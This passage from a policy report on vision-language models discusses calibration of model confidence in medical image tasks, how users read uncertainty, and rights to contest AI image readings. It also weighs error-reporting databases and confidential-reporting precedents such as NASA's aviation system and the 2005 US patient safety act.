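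The Pieces settlement is a useful model for VLMs because it requires the company to explain what its advertised error rates count. "Severe" and "hallucination" could each have several meanings, and a rate per sentence looks much lower than a rate per report. But the settlement binds only Pieces and sets no accuracy standard. Pieces can also avoid explaining its error rates by not advertising any, so a general law modelled on the settlement would need to require companies to measure their error rates too.

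### Can a VLM say when it is unsure?

A published rate covers thousands of images, but a user wants to know about the one in front of them. A VLM can state its confidence in each answer, and the number is useful if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers often sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

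ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open vision-language models with questions about medical images. It measured confidence mainly by asking each question 20 times and checking how consistently the model answered. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points, whereas a perfectly calibrated model would have a gap of 0. The largest Qwen model was 95% confident but right 65% of the time, and larger models were not consistently better calibrated than smaller ones.

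The confidence a model states in words can be uninformative. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) found that a small Qwen model stated 87% to 90% confidence regardless of its accuracy on degraded images.

A company can fairly easily correct the confidence levels its model states. Byun and colleagues used past answers to fit a formula that made each confidence level more realistic. For open questions, this cut the average calibration error of mid-sized models' stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042. But the formula kept the answers in the same order, so a wrong answer with high confidence still ranked above a right answer with lower confidence. In the extreme case, a model that is right 65% of the time could attach "65%" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but this would not help the user decide which answers to check.

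AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. One mid-sized model's stated confidence scored 0.52 on questions with a fixed set of answers. Byun and colleagues raised scores by an average of 5.3 percentage points by adding a signal of whether the answer was based on the image.

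Training also reduces calibration error on average. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) cut it by at least 60% in two small models. However, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* that a calibrated model can write that it should recheck, reach a wrong answer and still report high confidence. Some calibration training made confidence less sensitive to the model's own reasoning.

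Confidence scores are far from a dependable safeguard in drafts of X-ray reports. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a small model to give each sentence a confidence score from 0 to 10. A radiologist who checked only sentences scoring below 8 would still have to check two-thirds of all sentences, and about 44% of the 2,106 skipped sentences would lack support in the original report. The scores could help a radiologist decide what to check first, but they are too unreliable to justify skipping any sentences. Most of these experiments used small open models, so the largest commercial models may do better, but their makers should have to show that they do.

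### What users do with uncertainty

Even a good signal of uncertainty doesn't help if people misread it. Participants in Denecke and Gabarron's survey generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when it used words such as "probably". Tentative answers scored 3.9 to 5.7 out of 7 for confidence, and confident ones scored 4.0 to 5.8. In the 400-person experiment, highlighting uncertain words worked about as poorly as the disclaimer.

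Showing where models disagree looks more promising. In the test by Chen and colleagues described earlier, a summary of where nine descriptions differed helped blind participants spot far more unreliable claims. False alarms rose from 5 to 13, but fell from 21% to 11% of the claims participants flagged. Such a summary also identifies a particular claim, such as the shape of a bottle, that the user may be able to check by touch.

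Participants who heard all nine descriptions in full found almost as many problems, but most complained that there was too much to remember. One participant doubted a correct figure on a map because only some models had mentioned it. The experimenters asked participants to look for unreliable claims and gave them up to four minutes per image, so someone choosing a tin for dinner would probably notice fewer.

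The strongest objection to a duty to show uncertainty is that a precise but unreliable confidence figure is worse than none, because users are likely to trust a number like "90%". A law should therefore not require a percentage with every answer. It could require the company to show that any confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones on the kinds of image it sells the product to read. For dangerous tasks such as reading a dose, the product should decline to answer when the signal is low instead of leaving the user to interpret it.

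### Seeing the image and contesting the reading

A right to obtain the image would help people who never see the AI's output catch errors that no accuracy figure would reveal, such as a photograph of the wrong roof. This report earlier proposed giving renters a right to dated photographs and an answer from an employee who can cancel the charge. That right could extend to other affected people, who would also need the record linking the image to them and a deadline for the reply.

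The evidence for showing people the image consists of individual cases, mostly from insurance, in which homeowners got a decision reversed once they could compare the image with the house. No trial appears to have measured the effect. Disclosure should cost little where the company already stores the image, although staff have to answer disputes and may need to blur other people in security footage.

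A patient who can't read an MRI scan can take it to another radiologist, and a renter needs no expert to see that a reported dent isn't there. Critics' stronger objection is that few people will use their right to contest a reading, so a company can keep making the same error. Companies should therefore have to publish how many readings people contested and how many of those their staff reversed.

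The share of disputed bills that a company cancels doesn't show what share of all its bills were wrong. If a rental company sends 1,000 damage bills, customers dispute 50 and staff cancel 30 of those, it has cancelled 60% of disputed bills. Assuming that staff cancelled only wrong bills, at least 3% of all bills were wrong, but the true share could be far higher. To estimate it, someone has to check a random sample of the undisputed bills.

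### What an error report should contain

Adverse-event reports often lack the details needed to tell a perception error from a broken cable or a user's mistake. A shared database would have to include more than the image, output and software version that a court needs for one case.

| What to record | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| What the image really showed, and how anyone found out | Separates confirmed errors from disagreements |
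| Type of error: invented, missed, mislabelled or misread text | Groups similar errors from different sites |
| Image quality and source, such as the camera or scanner | Reveals problems with particular equipment |
| Relevant group, such as age or skin colour | Reveals higher error rates for some people |
| Who caught the error, and whether it caused harm | Captures errors that a person corrected in time |
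| Number of images the system read in that period | Lets analysts compare sites and versions |

Voluntary error reports would take staff time at hospitals and companies, and the images in them raise privacy concerns. A regulator could hold the images securely and publish only the coded details. Since people report only the errors they notice, sites should also recheck a small random sample of outputs, including "nothing found" results. Those samples can be used to estimate an error rate, while voluntary reports are better for discovering unfamiliar kinds of failure.

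### Why firms may stop measuring

Each of these records could help a plaintiff, so a company's lawyers, like a hospital's, may prefer not to measure errors at all. A rule that requires the company to disclose only what it knows would strengthen the case against measuring.

| Possible answer | Effect on measuring | Effect on injured people |
|---|---|---|
| Require every company to measure, by a set method | Removes the advantage of not knowing | They can use the results but must still prove their own case |
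| Let courts presume the worst if records are missing | Makes ignorance risky | Helps those who can afford to sue |
| Protect companies that meet a set error rate from liability | Rewards good results | Could defeat valid claims, especially from groups with higher error rates |
| Keep error reports confidential and out of court | Encourages reporting | Could hide useful evidence |

The usual model for confidential reports is aviation. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. Pilots have less reason to fear NASA because it doesn't regulate them. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence. The protection doesn't cover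 crimes or accidents.

Aviation's reporting system mainly protects individuals from punishment by a regulator. It doesn't give an airline immunity when passengers sue after a crash. A technology company that cites aviation to argue for immunity from lawsuits by injured patients is asking for much more than pilots receive.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is a closer precedent, from American healthcare. It lets hospitals and doctors send reports to listed patient safety organisations and generally keeps those reports out of lawsuits, while the patient's original medical records remain available. Under the Act, a hospital could report that a radiologist had corrected an AI draft, but the Act was written for healthcare providers and gives no similar privilege to a software company, a home insurer or a rental company.

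Confidential reporting can't replace compulsory sampling, because people can only report errors they notice. Pilots usually know when they have flown at the wrong altitude, but a radiologist who accepts a false all-clear doesn't know that anything was missed.

The most defensible arrangement would combine mandatory publication with confidential reporting. Companies and large deployers would have to measure a few specified error rates and publish them, whatever the results. Staff could confidentially report errors that caused no injury, and plaintiffs could not use those reports in court. Anyone who was hurt would still have access to the image, the output, the logs and any earlier warnings to the company. Published rates would still help plaintiffs, as companies would object, but a rate that every competitor must publish is less damaging than one that a lawyer finds in a single company's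 files, and a company with good results could use it in its defence.
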